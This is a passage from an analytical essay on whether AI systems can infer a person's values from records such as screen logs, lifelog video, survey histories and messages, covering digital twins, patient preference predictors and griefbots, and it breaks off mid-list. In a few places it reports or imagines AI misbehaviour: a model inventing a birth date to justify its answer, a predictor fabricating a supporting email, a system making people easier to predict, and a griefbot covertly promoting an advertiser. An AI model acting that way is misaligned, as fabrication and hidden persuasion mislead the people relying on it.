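Many of the statements were plain facts, such as where someone worked. Others came closer to values. For example, the program inferred from one person's food deliveries that they valued convenience and would pay for it. Those deliveries would also fit someone who wishes they cooked but gets home too tired.

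Participants' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some statements would suit almost anyone. One such statement was that a participant might feel stressed by a large number of unread emails. Shaikh and colleagues don't report how often participants would have accepted statements written about someone else.

Inboxes pose a further problem because other people write much of what is in them. One participant found that the program had treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests, with fairly high confidence.

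### Guessing at motives

A list of what someone does leaves out why they do it. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer the reasons. A language model looks for patterns and contradictions in a day's observations and proposes motives that could explain them. It then does the same with the motives from different days. One observation can support several motives. Someone who does a lot of administrative work may be taking on too much if they also volunteer for more, or procrastinating if important tasks sit unfinished.

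Nine people rated these motives and the statements from a General User Model on scales from −3 to 3. One of the General User Model's statements was that a particular timer website was part of a participant's work routine. The new system's output for the same person was that their productivity tools showed an intention to work but didn't always lead to it. Participants rated the motives higher for revealing something important about who they were (1.17 against −0.37) and slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, though a study of nine people could easily miss a real one.

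The motives also seem useful. In a second test, 12 people rated actions that an assistant proposed to take for them. When the assistant had access to their likely motives, participants thought its proposals met their underlying needs better (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale) and were just as useful for the task.

Some of the mistakes involved judgments about how people should live. For one participant, the system identified a tension between cooking with friends and his research, and presented it as a problem. He agreed that the two competed but didn't think anything was wrong, although he briefly wondered whether his life was "in disarray because I cook too much". Another participant was on spring break while the system recorded her activity, and felt that it described only who she was that week.

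The screenshots couldn't show that research was the participant's goal and cooking the lapse, so the model had to assume this. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that people act rationally given what they believe, and infers a web user's interests and values from clicks and scrolling. On that assumption, the columnist who can't stop scrolling through bad news wants to read it.

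### Predicting the next two minutes

A log of what a person does should at least help predict what they do next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, using a month of phone screenshots from 20 people, recorded in 2021 and covering about 1,800 hours of use. For each person, they trained a small model on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth week. Given 16 actions, such as opening an app or replying to a message, the model predicted the next eight. An action lasted about 15 seconds on average, so the predictions covered roughly the next two minutes.

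Another language model scored each prediction from 0 (nothing in common with what happened) to 1 (a perfect match). The personal models averaged 0.38. A larger general-purpose model that could look up the person's past actions averaged 0.27, so training on one person's data helped. About 17% of the personal models' predictions scored at least 0.5, the score for getting most of the actions right but missing some details. Among the tenth of predictions in which the models were most confident, 26% did. These results are respectable, given how many things a person might do next on a phone.

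However, one of the paper's examples is a person who snoozes their alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. A good model predicts that they will snooze it again. The model is scored only on predicting what the person does, so making it more accurate wouldn't reveal whether they would like to be someone who gets up at seven.

Some assistants also learn from how people respond to them. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built on a General User Model, that learns when a person wants help. It treats an accepted offer as a success and a dismissed one as a mistake. It also looks back for moments when it should have offered help, such as when the person kept repeating the same operation. Over a week with ten people, the F1 score for its timing rose from 0.20 to 0.52, where 1 would mean that every offer was wanted and the assistant missed no opportunity to help.

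The assistant learns quickly here, but it is learning a preference about interruptions. Zhao and colleagues describe a student who has a chatbot do her homework although she wants to master the subject. If she accepts each offer of help, an assistant that learns from which offers she accepts will offer to do more of her homework, much as a feed that learns from clicks shows more of what people click.

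### A week of video

A screen log misses what a person does away from the desk. Harris (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life From a Week of First-Person Video?*, tried to capture this by wearing a camera headset for a week. He took it off to sleep and wherever recording would have been illegal or unethical, and recorded 54 hours of video.

Harris extracted one frame every 30 seconds and had a language model describe each in a few sentences. The model then merged these descriptions into summaries covering a minute, ten minutes, an hour and a day. Harris trained two models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on the resulting 3,625 summaries, without giving them the video. The experiment cost $92.

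Harris then asked each model 13 questions about himself. GPT-4o answered seven correctly, four roughly correctly and two incorrectly. It correctly answered that he lived in Pittsburgh, was right-handed and had wrestling as his favorite sport, though halfway through the week it had answered football. Both models also correctly answered that he was allergic to nuts, which no summary had stated. Harris suspects that they inferred this from the nut-free spread in his sandwiches.

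GPT-4o mini got only two answers right, and both models invented details. GPT-4o gave the wrong names for his partner and his cat. It correctly gave his age as 28, but when he asked how it knew, it cited an invented birth date that would have made him 30.

None of the 13 questions was about values, but the training data already contained claims about them. One of the hour-long summaries ended with the statement that his activities showed a "commitment to creativity, technology, and personal well-being". The frames showed what he did for an hour, and the summarising model added the commitment. GPT-4o then learned from that sentence in the same way as from a description of his laptop. Alpay and Alpay's labels for observations and interpretations are meant to prevent this kind of mixing.

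### Longer recordings and old photographs

*EgoMonth* (2026) goes well beyond a week, using first-person video spanning 20 to 120 days to test whether models can find rare events and recognise long-term habits. *EgoSelf* (2026) builds a profile of a person from several days of video by grouping recurring behaviours and treating them as preferences. Older lifelog research mostly looked for other things. For example, *Know Yourself* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used wristband and phone data to predict sleep quality, mood and personality.

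Most people already have years of photographs on their phones. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memories and Beyond*, collected 2,508 photos and videos from seven people, spanning more than six years. The owners added notes on what was happening, how they had felt and what each picture showed about their preferences. A language model then turned the notes into dialogues.

The researchers tested other models on three kinds of task: recalling events, describing the owner's habits and motives, and ranking options in a new situation as the owner would. The models consistently did worst at ranking, even though the owners' notes gave them much more information than the pictures alone could.

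The way photographs are recorded also affects what they show. The collection included 815 pictures and videos of leisure and entertainment, 128 of work or study and 8 of medical care. A system that judged what mattered to these people by counting pictures would infer that they cared little about their work and hardly at all about their health.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a way to tell lasting preferences from passing ones. Their method gives a preference more weight if it comes up often, over a long period and recently. This is sensible for deciding whether someone still likes sushi, and they report that it improved the models' answers. The method works less well for values that people rarely get to act on. If Ines once spent a weekend driving across the country to sit with a sick friend, the archive might contain one photograph of the trip, and the method would give it less weight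 than her many photographs of lunch.

### Copying the person instead

Because it is hard to infer what a person values, a developer could instead try to build a system that behaves as the person would. *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality*, an online proposal, suggests that 1,000 volunteers wear cameras all their waking hours for several years. A model would learn to predict each volunteer's next action from everything the camera had recorded before it. At 14 hours a day for five years, each person would contribute 25,550 hours of video. The proposal estimates that collecting the data would cost about $1.4 million, based on storage prices in August 2024.

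The proposal argues that video is closer to human thought than internet text is, because published writing leaves out the drafts and experiences behind it. On safety, it claims that a copy's values would be no worse than those of the person it copied, that its intelligence would at first be limited to roughly a human level, and that developers could choose to copy people who want to make AI safer.

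Copying a person's behaviour has a theoretical advantage over inferring their values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. A system that copies the person doesn't need to separate them, because it only has to reproduce the behaviour.

For the same reason, a perfect copy of Ines would repeat her mistakes. It would watch television on the evenings she meant to paint and expect too much of the next pottery course. It might comfort her sister, but it would be a poor advocate for Ines because it wouldn't help her avoid those mistakes. If it worked faster than she does or handled more decisions, it would make more mistakes than she does.

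A defender could reply that we can ask a good copy of Ines what it cares about and, given the facts and time to reflect, it will answer as she would. That answer would be close to reflective endorsement, and being able to get it is probably the best reason to want such a copy.

But the recordings would contain few evenings on which Ines was rested, informed and thinking about her life, so the copy would have to guess how she behaves in that state. The proposal acknowledges this weakness. A camera also doesn't record thoughts, and many ways of thinking could produce the same footage but lead to different behavior in unfamiliar situations. The proposal predicts that enough video would rule out most of the wrong ones, but doesn't test this. One commenter, who is building a copy from a very long text prompt, replied that most video contains so little information that a written description could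 replace it.

Today's systems are far from a copy that could settle the matter. The phone models, each trained on two weeks of data, correctly predicted most of the next two minutes about one time in six. Those models were small, and five years of video is far more data, but Ines's advocate would have to predict how she would respond to questions she had never faced.

### What a personal history adds to a good guess

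Digital twins are simpler copies of people, because they only have to answer questions as the person would. Researchers have built them for thousands of people from survey and interview answers. They can measure how much a personal history adds by comparing the same model's answers with and without it.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises two encouraging early results. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews and tested them on a long-running survey of social attitudes. Because people don't always repeat their answers, the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks apart. The twins scored 0.83 on this measure, compared with 0.74 for a model given only demographic facts. Another team then created Twin-2K-500, a public set of answers from 2,058 Americans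 to more than 500 questions each. Twins built from these answers scored 0.88 on a similar measure.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test by running 19 new studies with 1,784 of the original participants. The studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and compared each person's answers with their twin's. Accuracy was calculated by dividing the difference between the two answers by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83.

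| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A program could reach an accuracy of about 0.748 on this scale without knowing anything about the people whose answers it predicts. If true answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would be wrong by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. On a seven-point scale with evenly spread answers, always choosing 4 would score 0.71. It is more useful to compare the rows of the table, where more than 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over 14 demographic facts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

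The correlations are more informative, because they measure whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. The full history did help, but it raised the correlation only to 0.197. If two people answer a question differently, a correlation that size means their twins would put them in the right order about 56% of the time, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. The figure would be about 55% with demographic facts alone and 50% by chance. Peng and colleagues point out that height and intelligence are correlated about as strongly as the twins' answers are with people's own.

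The twins also failed to copy people's errors faithfully. Their answers were more rational and more stereotyped than people's, and varied less from one person to another. Where the model lacks information about Ines, her twin reflects the model's own tendencies, so an advocate built this way might be sensible in ways she never would be and doesn't want.

### Which answers help, and with which questions

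Results published in 2026 are partly more favourable. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a German household survey that asks each person hundreds of questions, and tested the twins on 183 questions they had held back. In the best of 60 combinations of model and method, the twins' answers had a correlation of 0.59 with people's real answers, three times what Peng and colleagues found. Twins given more of a person's answers did better, although the last quarter of the answers added little.

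The difference is probably due largely to the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann held back questions from the same survey that supplied the history, and questions in one survey tend to be related. Someone who says they are satisfied with their income, for example, is probably also satisfied with their standard of living. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects that were often missing from the history. Krier's advocate would have to answer both kinds of question, but it is most needed for those its history doesn't cover.

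Giving a model less information can also improve its predictions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested how well a small model could predict whether people would say they would buy various products at given prices. With a person's entire survey history, the model was right 57% of the time in one round of the survey and 56% in another. Accuracy rose to 62% and 63% when the model instead received the person's answers to seven questions, about restraint in spending and the wish to own distinctive brands, and a rule for when each should count. People gave the same answer in both rounds 85% of the time, so the model's accuracy could still improve a lot.

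Larger models that read the whole history did no better than the small model with seven answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found something similar when they gave a model the two most relevant values instead of a person's full profile. In both cases, the model apparently had enough information about the person but was bad at picking out what mattered for the question.

*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) mostly shows that knowing how someone spends money helps to predict what they will say they would buy. The researchers sorted each person's survey answers into their background, how they make decisions and what they value. This improved accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points over the raw history, and most of the gain came from the part on what the person values. That part mainly covered budgets, attitudes to risk and willingness to pay, while the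 answers to a questionnaire about broader values went into the background part. The gain also came largely from questions about buying products.

These twins still only have to match what people say in surveys, and matching the average answers is much easier than matching one person's. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a thought experiment. Suppose researchers shuffled the twins' answers at random, so that each person received someone else's. The averages and spread would stay the same, but the answers would no longer contain any information about individuals.

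Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with Twin-2K-500 and found that the twins could reproduce average effects, but their answers showed little about which people differed from the average. The researchers suspected that people's answer histories were irrelevant to many of the tasks, so they added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, where knowing a person's party should help. Newer models and richer histories improved some results in that study, but not reliably enough for twins to replace human participants.

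## Can a record speak for someone who can no longer answer?

Researchers can check a person's digital twin by asking both the same questions and comparing their answers. They can't do this when the person is unconscious or dead, which is also when other people most need an answer.

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite evidence that between a quarter and a third of adult inpatients can't decide for themselves when they face an important decision about their treatment. Some have written an advance directive, which sets out the treatments they would want. Most haven't, and many directives are too vague for the case at hand. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to choose. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would choose if able, even if the surrogate would prefer something else.

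Researchers test surrogates by asking patients which treatments they would want in an imagined illness and separately asking their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. According to Funer and Hempeler, surrogates get about a third of the answers wrong. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports median agreement of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. In one of the studies it lists, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate.

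### A model trained on the patient's writing

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that software might do better. Their Patient Preference Predictor, a population baseline for medical decisions, would use a large survey of what people want in various medical situations to predict a patient's wishes from facts such as age, gender and religion. Critics objected that it would fail to respect the individual patient even if it were accurate. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares using it to sentencing an offender according to how often people of the same race reoffend.

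*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version, the P4, meant to avoid this objection. The paper begins with S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops and whose brain is severely damaged. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Even if a survey showed that most women like her would refuse it, a P4 trained on her own writing might indicate that she would accept it.

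The P4 would be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own records. A developer would take a trained model and continue training it on a smaller body of text, made up of the patient's emails, posts and health records, and perhaps their browsing and shopping history. The developer could give the health records more weight than the shopping history by training the model on them more often. Doctors or relatives could then ask the model which treatments the patient would want, how the patient would want others to make the decision, and how sure the patient would be.

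Earp and colleagues also describe versions that learn from questionnaires about treatment, from games that force people to trade one good against another, or from what relatives report. S's answers to questions about ventilators would be close to an informal advance directive, whereas she wrote her emails for other purposes. The name P4 covers both kinds of version, so a successful test with questionnaires is weak evidence that a version using emails would work.

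### Quote the patient or imitate them?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the idea fails whatever the record contains. A P4 is supposed to be accurate and to base its predictions on values the patient expressed. It can do both only if the record contains relevant statements, which people could then read themselves. If the record contains none, the model will still answer, using patterns learned from other people's writing. Marchegiani imagines a model that has picked up a correlation between refusing life support and a taste for Chinese takeaways and horror films. If it guessed a patient's wishes correctly, its guess would be right in the same way as the older predictor's, but less transparent.

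Marchegiani illustrates the dilemma with Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice told a close friend a month before the crash that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A personalised patient preference predictor (P4) would probably predict her preference correctly, but her family would learn more from the conversation, which was recent, private and serious. In another version, she had never written about anything relevant, and the P4 would make its prediction with the same confidence.

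In the third version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin. She wrote in support of this teaching many times. Recently she told a friend she was having doubts, but she hid them from her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a P4 to repeat the view that appears most often, which is the one Alice had begun to question. A developer could reduce this risk by including the date and recipient of each message in the training text. The model would still have to learn that a doubt confided to one friend can be better evidence of her views than many messages to her family.

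As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever. It would use vector search to find the patient's messages that are closest in meaning to the doctor's question. Vector search represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and compares the lists. The family would see Alice's exact words with the date, the recipient and a link to the original. But they might also discover an affair, or read what her friends had told her in confidence.

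Retrieval also involves more interpretation than it seems to. In Marchegiani's sample output, the program sorts what it finds into evidence for and against continued treatment. It lists Alice's organ donor registration as evidence against, and her remark that faith is a big part of who she is as evidence for. Both classifications are guesses, since plenty of organ donors would want every treatment available and religions differ on when doctors may stop treatment. A family in a hurry might count the items on each side without questioning how they were sorted.

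### Between a clear statement and silence

Marchegiani's argument hardly allows for records that contain many weak clues. Suppose Ines has a severe stroke, and her diary never mentions life support but contains 20 remarks, made over the years, about hating needing help with a broken wrist or admiring an uncle who refused a last round of chemotherapy. Suppose each remark is 1.3 times as likely from someone who would refuse long-term life support as from someone who would accept it. If the probability of refusal was 50% beforehand, one remark raises it to 57%, and 20 independent remarks would raise it to 99.5% (1.3²⁰ ≈ 190). But one person's remarks are never independent, and if these 20 provided only as much evidence as five independent ones, the probability would be 79%.

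That would still be useful to know. A search for "life support" might find none of the remarks, and a relative who received all 20 might not weigh them well. So a predictor does seem to have a use when the record contains no clear wish but does contain remarks that suggest one.

Marchegiani could reply that the figure of 1.3 has to come from how other people who made similar remarks went on to choose. This is true, but it also applies to clear statements. To treat Alice's message as a refusal, her family must assume that people who say such things about a news story would stand by them in a hospital bed. It is better to distinguish clues by whether they concern a person's reasons. Ines could recognise her dislike of dependence as a reason to refuse treatment, while nobody would see a takeaway order that way.

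It is unclear whether such clues add much in practice, and the evidence from digital twins is discouraging. On new questions, twins given more than 500 of a person's survey answers did barely better than twins given 14 demographic facts. The obvious test for a P4 is to compare its predictions with those of the same model given only the patient's age and background, and with those of a model trained on somebody else's emails.

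Marchegiani also discounts the more successful twins because their developers put a whole interview into the model's prompt, and years of a person's digital footprint would probably be too long to fit. That is true of only some records. Models that accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, have been available since 2024. Someone who writes 1,000 words of messages a day would fill such a prompt in two years, but if Ines writes 300 words a fortnight, her diary would take 96 years. Robert Shields's 37.5 million words would need 50 prompts.

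Even a record too long for the prompt isn't a serious obstacle, because the vector search that Marchegiani recommends could choose which passages to include. The model would then make a prediction and show the passages it was based on. If the search found nothing relevant, the program could report that instead of guessing. Relatives who distrusted the prediction could ignore it and read the quotations. This seems better than a P4 that can't show its sources or a retriever that leaves the family to weigh all the passages, though nobody appears to have tested it on patients.

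In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), who proposed the P4, answer their many critics and suggest that it could give reasons. It might cite, for example, an email John sent a friend in June 1990 saying he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. This works only if the email exists, and a fine-tuned model could make one up, much as the model trained on a week of Harris's video invented a birth date to support its answer.

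### A prediction that nobody can confirm

Sharadin doubts that a language model is the right kind of tool for predicting a patient's medical preferences. Earp and colleagues reasoned that language models are built to predict, so they should be able to predict these preferences given good enough data. Sharadin replies that climate models are also built to predict, and no amount of data would make them predict medical preferences. A language model learns to predict the next word, which is a different task from predicting what a patient would want.

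This shows only that the training doesn't guarantee the ability, which the models may still have. Models given a minute of diary a day learned something about the people who recorded it. Earp and colleagues mostly appeal to results of this kind and quote another commentator's advice to "build them and find out".

One of their comparisons is misleading, however. They cite digital twins that reached about 85%, and say that accuracy around this level would be much better than that of most surrogates. But the 85%, as they explain, is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks, while the surrogates' two thirds is a plain percentage of correct answers. In a hypothetical case where people repeat 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the twin would score 85% but be hardly any more accurate than a relative.

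Sharadin also worries that a model's answers can depend on irrelevant features of the question, such as its politeness or punctuation, and that fine-tuning can change which wordings work. The prediction of a patient's wishes might therefore vary with how the doctor types the question. Using simulated data, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues found in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that prompt design mattered when GPT-4 predicted individual choices about transplants. Earp and colleagues propose combining the answers to many wordings and training the staff who ask the questions. They note that wording sways people's answers too. Combining answers should help. If half the wordings produced "yes" and half "no", the program ought to report that it can't predict the patient's choice.

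It is harder to establish whether a stable answer is correct. Earp and colleagues give four reasons why nobody can confirm it with the patient. There may be no record of what the patient wanted. The patient can't answer now. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask them later. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want. Earp and colleagues point out that these problems affect every method, including asking the family, so they would test all methods on people who can still answer, and where possible on people about to lose that ability.

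This is probably the best available test, but it doesn't measure what the P4's designers now want to predict. A post on the BMJ's blog site describes how a team building a resuscitation tool got stuck on what it should predict. They could train it to predict the instruction in the patient's file, the one the patient would have wanted, the one the patient and doctor would have agreed on, or whether doctors would attempt resuscitation. In response to the philosopher Ben Schwan, Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen differently. Their example is a patient who would have refused a drip out of fear of needles.

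That is close to what "value" means here. But suppose researchers ask a healthy person with the same fear whether they would accept the drip, and the person says no. A P4 that recommended the drip because it fit the person's deeper values would be marked wrong, and the program rated most accurate would be the one that predicted the choices the phobia produces.

Funer and Hempeler raise a different objection, which applies even to a perfect predictor. Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they argue that an advance directive is an act as well as evidence. A person who signs one makes a decision, as with a will, whereas a prediction that S would want tube feeding isn't a decision by S. Earp and colleagues agree that an explicit instruction should come first, so the two groups mostly disagree about where to put effort. Funer and Hempeler would rather help more people write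 directives, while Earp and colleagues reply that decades of such efforts have had limited success.

Sharadin also compares the P4 to the recommender systems of video sites. A system rewarded for accurate predictions can raise its score by making people easier to predict. This danger seems small when the patient is unconscious and can't hear the prediction. It would be greater if people used a P4 earlier, for instance to draft their own advance directives, as several commentators have suggested. Someone who has never thought about ventilators might accept whatever the draft contains.

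### Tests on people who can still answer

As Earp and colleagues note, two of the P4's critics and their colleagues built the first working predictor. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. The models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used demographic facts, another added information of the kind found in health records, and the third added answers about personal values and preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did.

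*When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast about the study, reports that the partners were right about 58% of the time, the demographic model more than 60% and the personalised model more than 70%. The survey had asked people how important it was to them not to be a burden or not to die alone, yet age, sex and similar facts contributed most to the predictions. On these figures, all the personal information in the personalised model added at most about ten percentage points.

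The 58% figure may also understate the partners' accuracy, because a fair number of them answered that they didn't know. If 20% did so and the researchers counted this as wrong, the partners who gave an answer were right 72.5% of the time (58/80), slightly better than the best model. How impressive the models' accuracy is also depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

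Average accuracy also hides the cases for which Earp and colleagues designed the P4. Suppose 70% of women like S would refuse tube feeding. A predictor that uses only demographic facts would recommend refusal for all of them. It would be right 70% of the time, but wrong about every woman who wanted to continue. A personal record is worth having only if it helps identify those women, so researchers should report how often a predictor is right about people whose wishes are unusual for their group.

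A predictor that is right 70% of the time could still help a surrogate. If the surrogate is right two thirds of the time and the two make unrelated errors, they will agree on 57% of yes-or-no decisions and be right in 82% of those. When they disagree, the predictor will be right only 54% of the time, so the family would learn little from it in the hardest cases. But their errors probably overlap, because unusual wishes are hard for both relatives and software to predict, and that would make agreement less reassuring.

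Starke and colleagues' models used nothing the participants had written, and neither do several later programs, although these learn from individuals. The current project at the National University of Singapore, described on NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page, learns what matters to a person by taking them through structured scenarios. The page reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and its users, and refers to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* by Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025).

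Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* describes a study in which participants worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to a terminal illness with an unresolved family conflict. They committed to a choice before seeing a program's recommendation, so it couldn't influence them. Between rounds they could correct the program's account of their preferences, which is sensible in a planning tool but isn't possible for a patient in a coma. They tended to disagree with the program over guilt towards their family, what they could afford and the real odds of recovery, all of which make such decisions hard.

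Even a direct comparison between such a program and surrogates could mislead. Suppose 12 patients each face five choices, and the program predicts 48 of the 60 correctly (80%) while the patients' surrogates predict 33 (55%). With only 12 surrogates, two or three unusually poor ones could account for much of the gap. Part of the program's lead would probably also come from better information, because it would have learned from the patient's own answers to similar dilemmas, while an unaided surrogate has to rely on memory.

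When people have answered such dilemmas, a language model may not be the best way to use their answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested models on choices about who should receive a donated kidney. Seeing 20 of a person's earlier choices hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people were allowed to be undecided, so the examples contained enough information but the language models did not make use of it. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, got a somewhat better result with simulated cancer patients. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

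The main advantage of a language model over a small network fitted to 20 choices is that it can read ordinary writing, but the tests on treatment decisions haven't measured this ability. A fair trial would give a model the emails and diaries of people who are still well, have it predict their treatment choices, and compare its predictions with those of relatives and a purely demographic model.

Clinical use is further off. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that no hospital has adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years since researchers first proposed one. They blame the predictors' design more than their accuracy. Most proposals imitate an advance directive by producing a few general preferences for every situation, but in intensive care after a brain injury, the prognosis and the options change over time. A prediction that Ines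 would refuse "life support" doesn't settle whether she would accept a ventilator for ten days while doctors find out how much she might recover.

### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Other people have built chatbots from similar records because they missed someone. After Roman Mazurenko died in a road accident in Moscow in 2015, Eugenia Kuyda, a friend who ran a software company, trained a chatbot on more than 8,000 lines of his text messages. Project December, which the programmer Jason Rohrer launched in 2020, needed only a short description of a person and a sample of how they talked, and a general language model supplied the rest. In 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Joshua Barbeau had used it to talk to a simulation of his fiancée almost eight years after her death. HereAfter AI instead interviews people while they are alive, and later answers their relatives' questions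 by playing back recorded stories.

These services, often called griefbots, differ in the same way as Marchegiani's two proposals. HereAfter AI retrieves what a person said. Project December generates new sentences, and most of the opinions in them must come from the general model, because a short description of a person contains so few. Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker call programs that generate new content "generative ghosts" and distinguish those that speak as the dead person from those that speak about them. "She often wrote that she hated hospitals" may prompt a listener to ask when and to whom she wrote it, whereas "I hate hospitals" in a familiar voice sounds like testimony.

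Research on how faithful such imitations are has mostly tested whether people can tell them from the original. In one of the best examples, mentioned in Earp and colleagues' first paper, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model. Experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his answer from a set of five. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and chose an imitation the rest of the time.

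Dennett was alive to comment, and thought that most of the machine's answers were pretty good but that a few got his views wrong. Only he could judge this with full authority, and he died in 2024. He had also spent decades publishing his opinions on the subjects of the questions. A text-message archive is a much poorer source of anyone's views on euthanasia or the sale of the family house. No study seems to have checked a griefbot's statements on new questions against what the person had privately said they valued.

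Mourners often report that a bot sounds right, but style is much easier to learn than values. Every message a person sends contains their vocabulary, jokes and punctuation, but very few reveal what they would sacrifice for what, so a model trained to predict the next word will pick up the style first. Suppose half of bots have the dead person's values right, and mourners recognise the voice in 95% of those and 85% of the rest. Recognition would then raise the probability that a bot's values are right from 50% to only 53%. The mourners' wish to hear the person again also contributes to this recognition. Participants in Yun and colleagues' study found even answers based on random values fairly like themselves.

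Mourners may also recognise only the side of the person that they knew. Alice's parents would find a devout Alice entirely convincing, because that is how she wrote to them, but her friend might not. Marchegiani warns that a P4 that used a patient's own turns of phrase would distress the family and make its guess feel like the patient's actual wish, and suggests that another model could put the output into neutral language. This would remove a misleading cue without losing any evidence.

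In a 2024 paper on griefbots, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska imagine a service that simulates a user's grandmother. When the free trial of the premium version ends, the simulation starts recommending a food delivery company. Its voice and manner are as convincing as before, but the recommendation comes from an advertiser.

In May 2025, a court in Arizona watched an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey, who had died in a road-rage shooting in 2021, forgive the man who shot him. Pelkey's sister wrote the words. She wasn't ready to forgive the man herself, but believed her brother would have. The judge praised the video and said the forgiveness felt genuine. Pelkey's sister may well have been right, since she had known him all his life. But the judge could have learned as much if the sister had read the statement aloud and explained why she believed it.

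## Does asking the person about the record correct it?

Ines can still explain what she meant, unlike the patients and the dead. A system that has read her diary and evening log could use them to decide what to ask her, then base its conclusions about her values on her answers.

Records are good at showing that something needs explaining but poor at explaining it, so it makes sense to use them to decide what to ask the person. Everyone who takes Schwartz's questionnaire gets the same 57 items, and none of them is about painting. A system with Ines's records could instead say, "You've written six times this spring that you want to paint, and you've painted for five hours. What got in the way?" Nobody could have asked her that without the records, and she can answer in a minute. The question also gives her something specific to think about, whereas a general question about her values would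 probably get a general answer.

### One question about why she writes

In the earlier example of ten diary entries, more entries couldn't settle whether the writer was a careerist writing about what she loves (70%) or a painter complaining about what gets in her way (30%). Asking her why she writes so much about work could help. Suppose 80% of people who write about their frustrations would say they were venting, as would 20% of people who write about what matters to them. If she says she was venting, the probability that she values her career most falls from 70% to 37% (0.14/0.38).

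A diarist may find it easier to explain why she wrote an entry than to describe her values. Her answers also help the system interpret the rest of the diary. If it picked five entries at random and asked why she wrote each one, it would get a rough idea of how often she writes to complain.

### Asking where the model is least sure

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a program that chooses its questions in a similar way, though it starts from recordings of a simple game and not from a diary. They call it Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. In their first study, 21 people taught it what they meant by "respectful". The game has four orchards, each with its own owner, and a blue agent that moves around them collecting apples. There is also garbage, which earns the agent nothing. The program works in five steps:

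1. It sorts a large pool of recorded games into groups and shows the person a typical game from each, so that the examples differ.
2. The person says whether the blue agent behaved respectfully in each game, and why.
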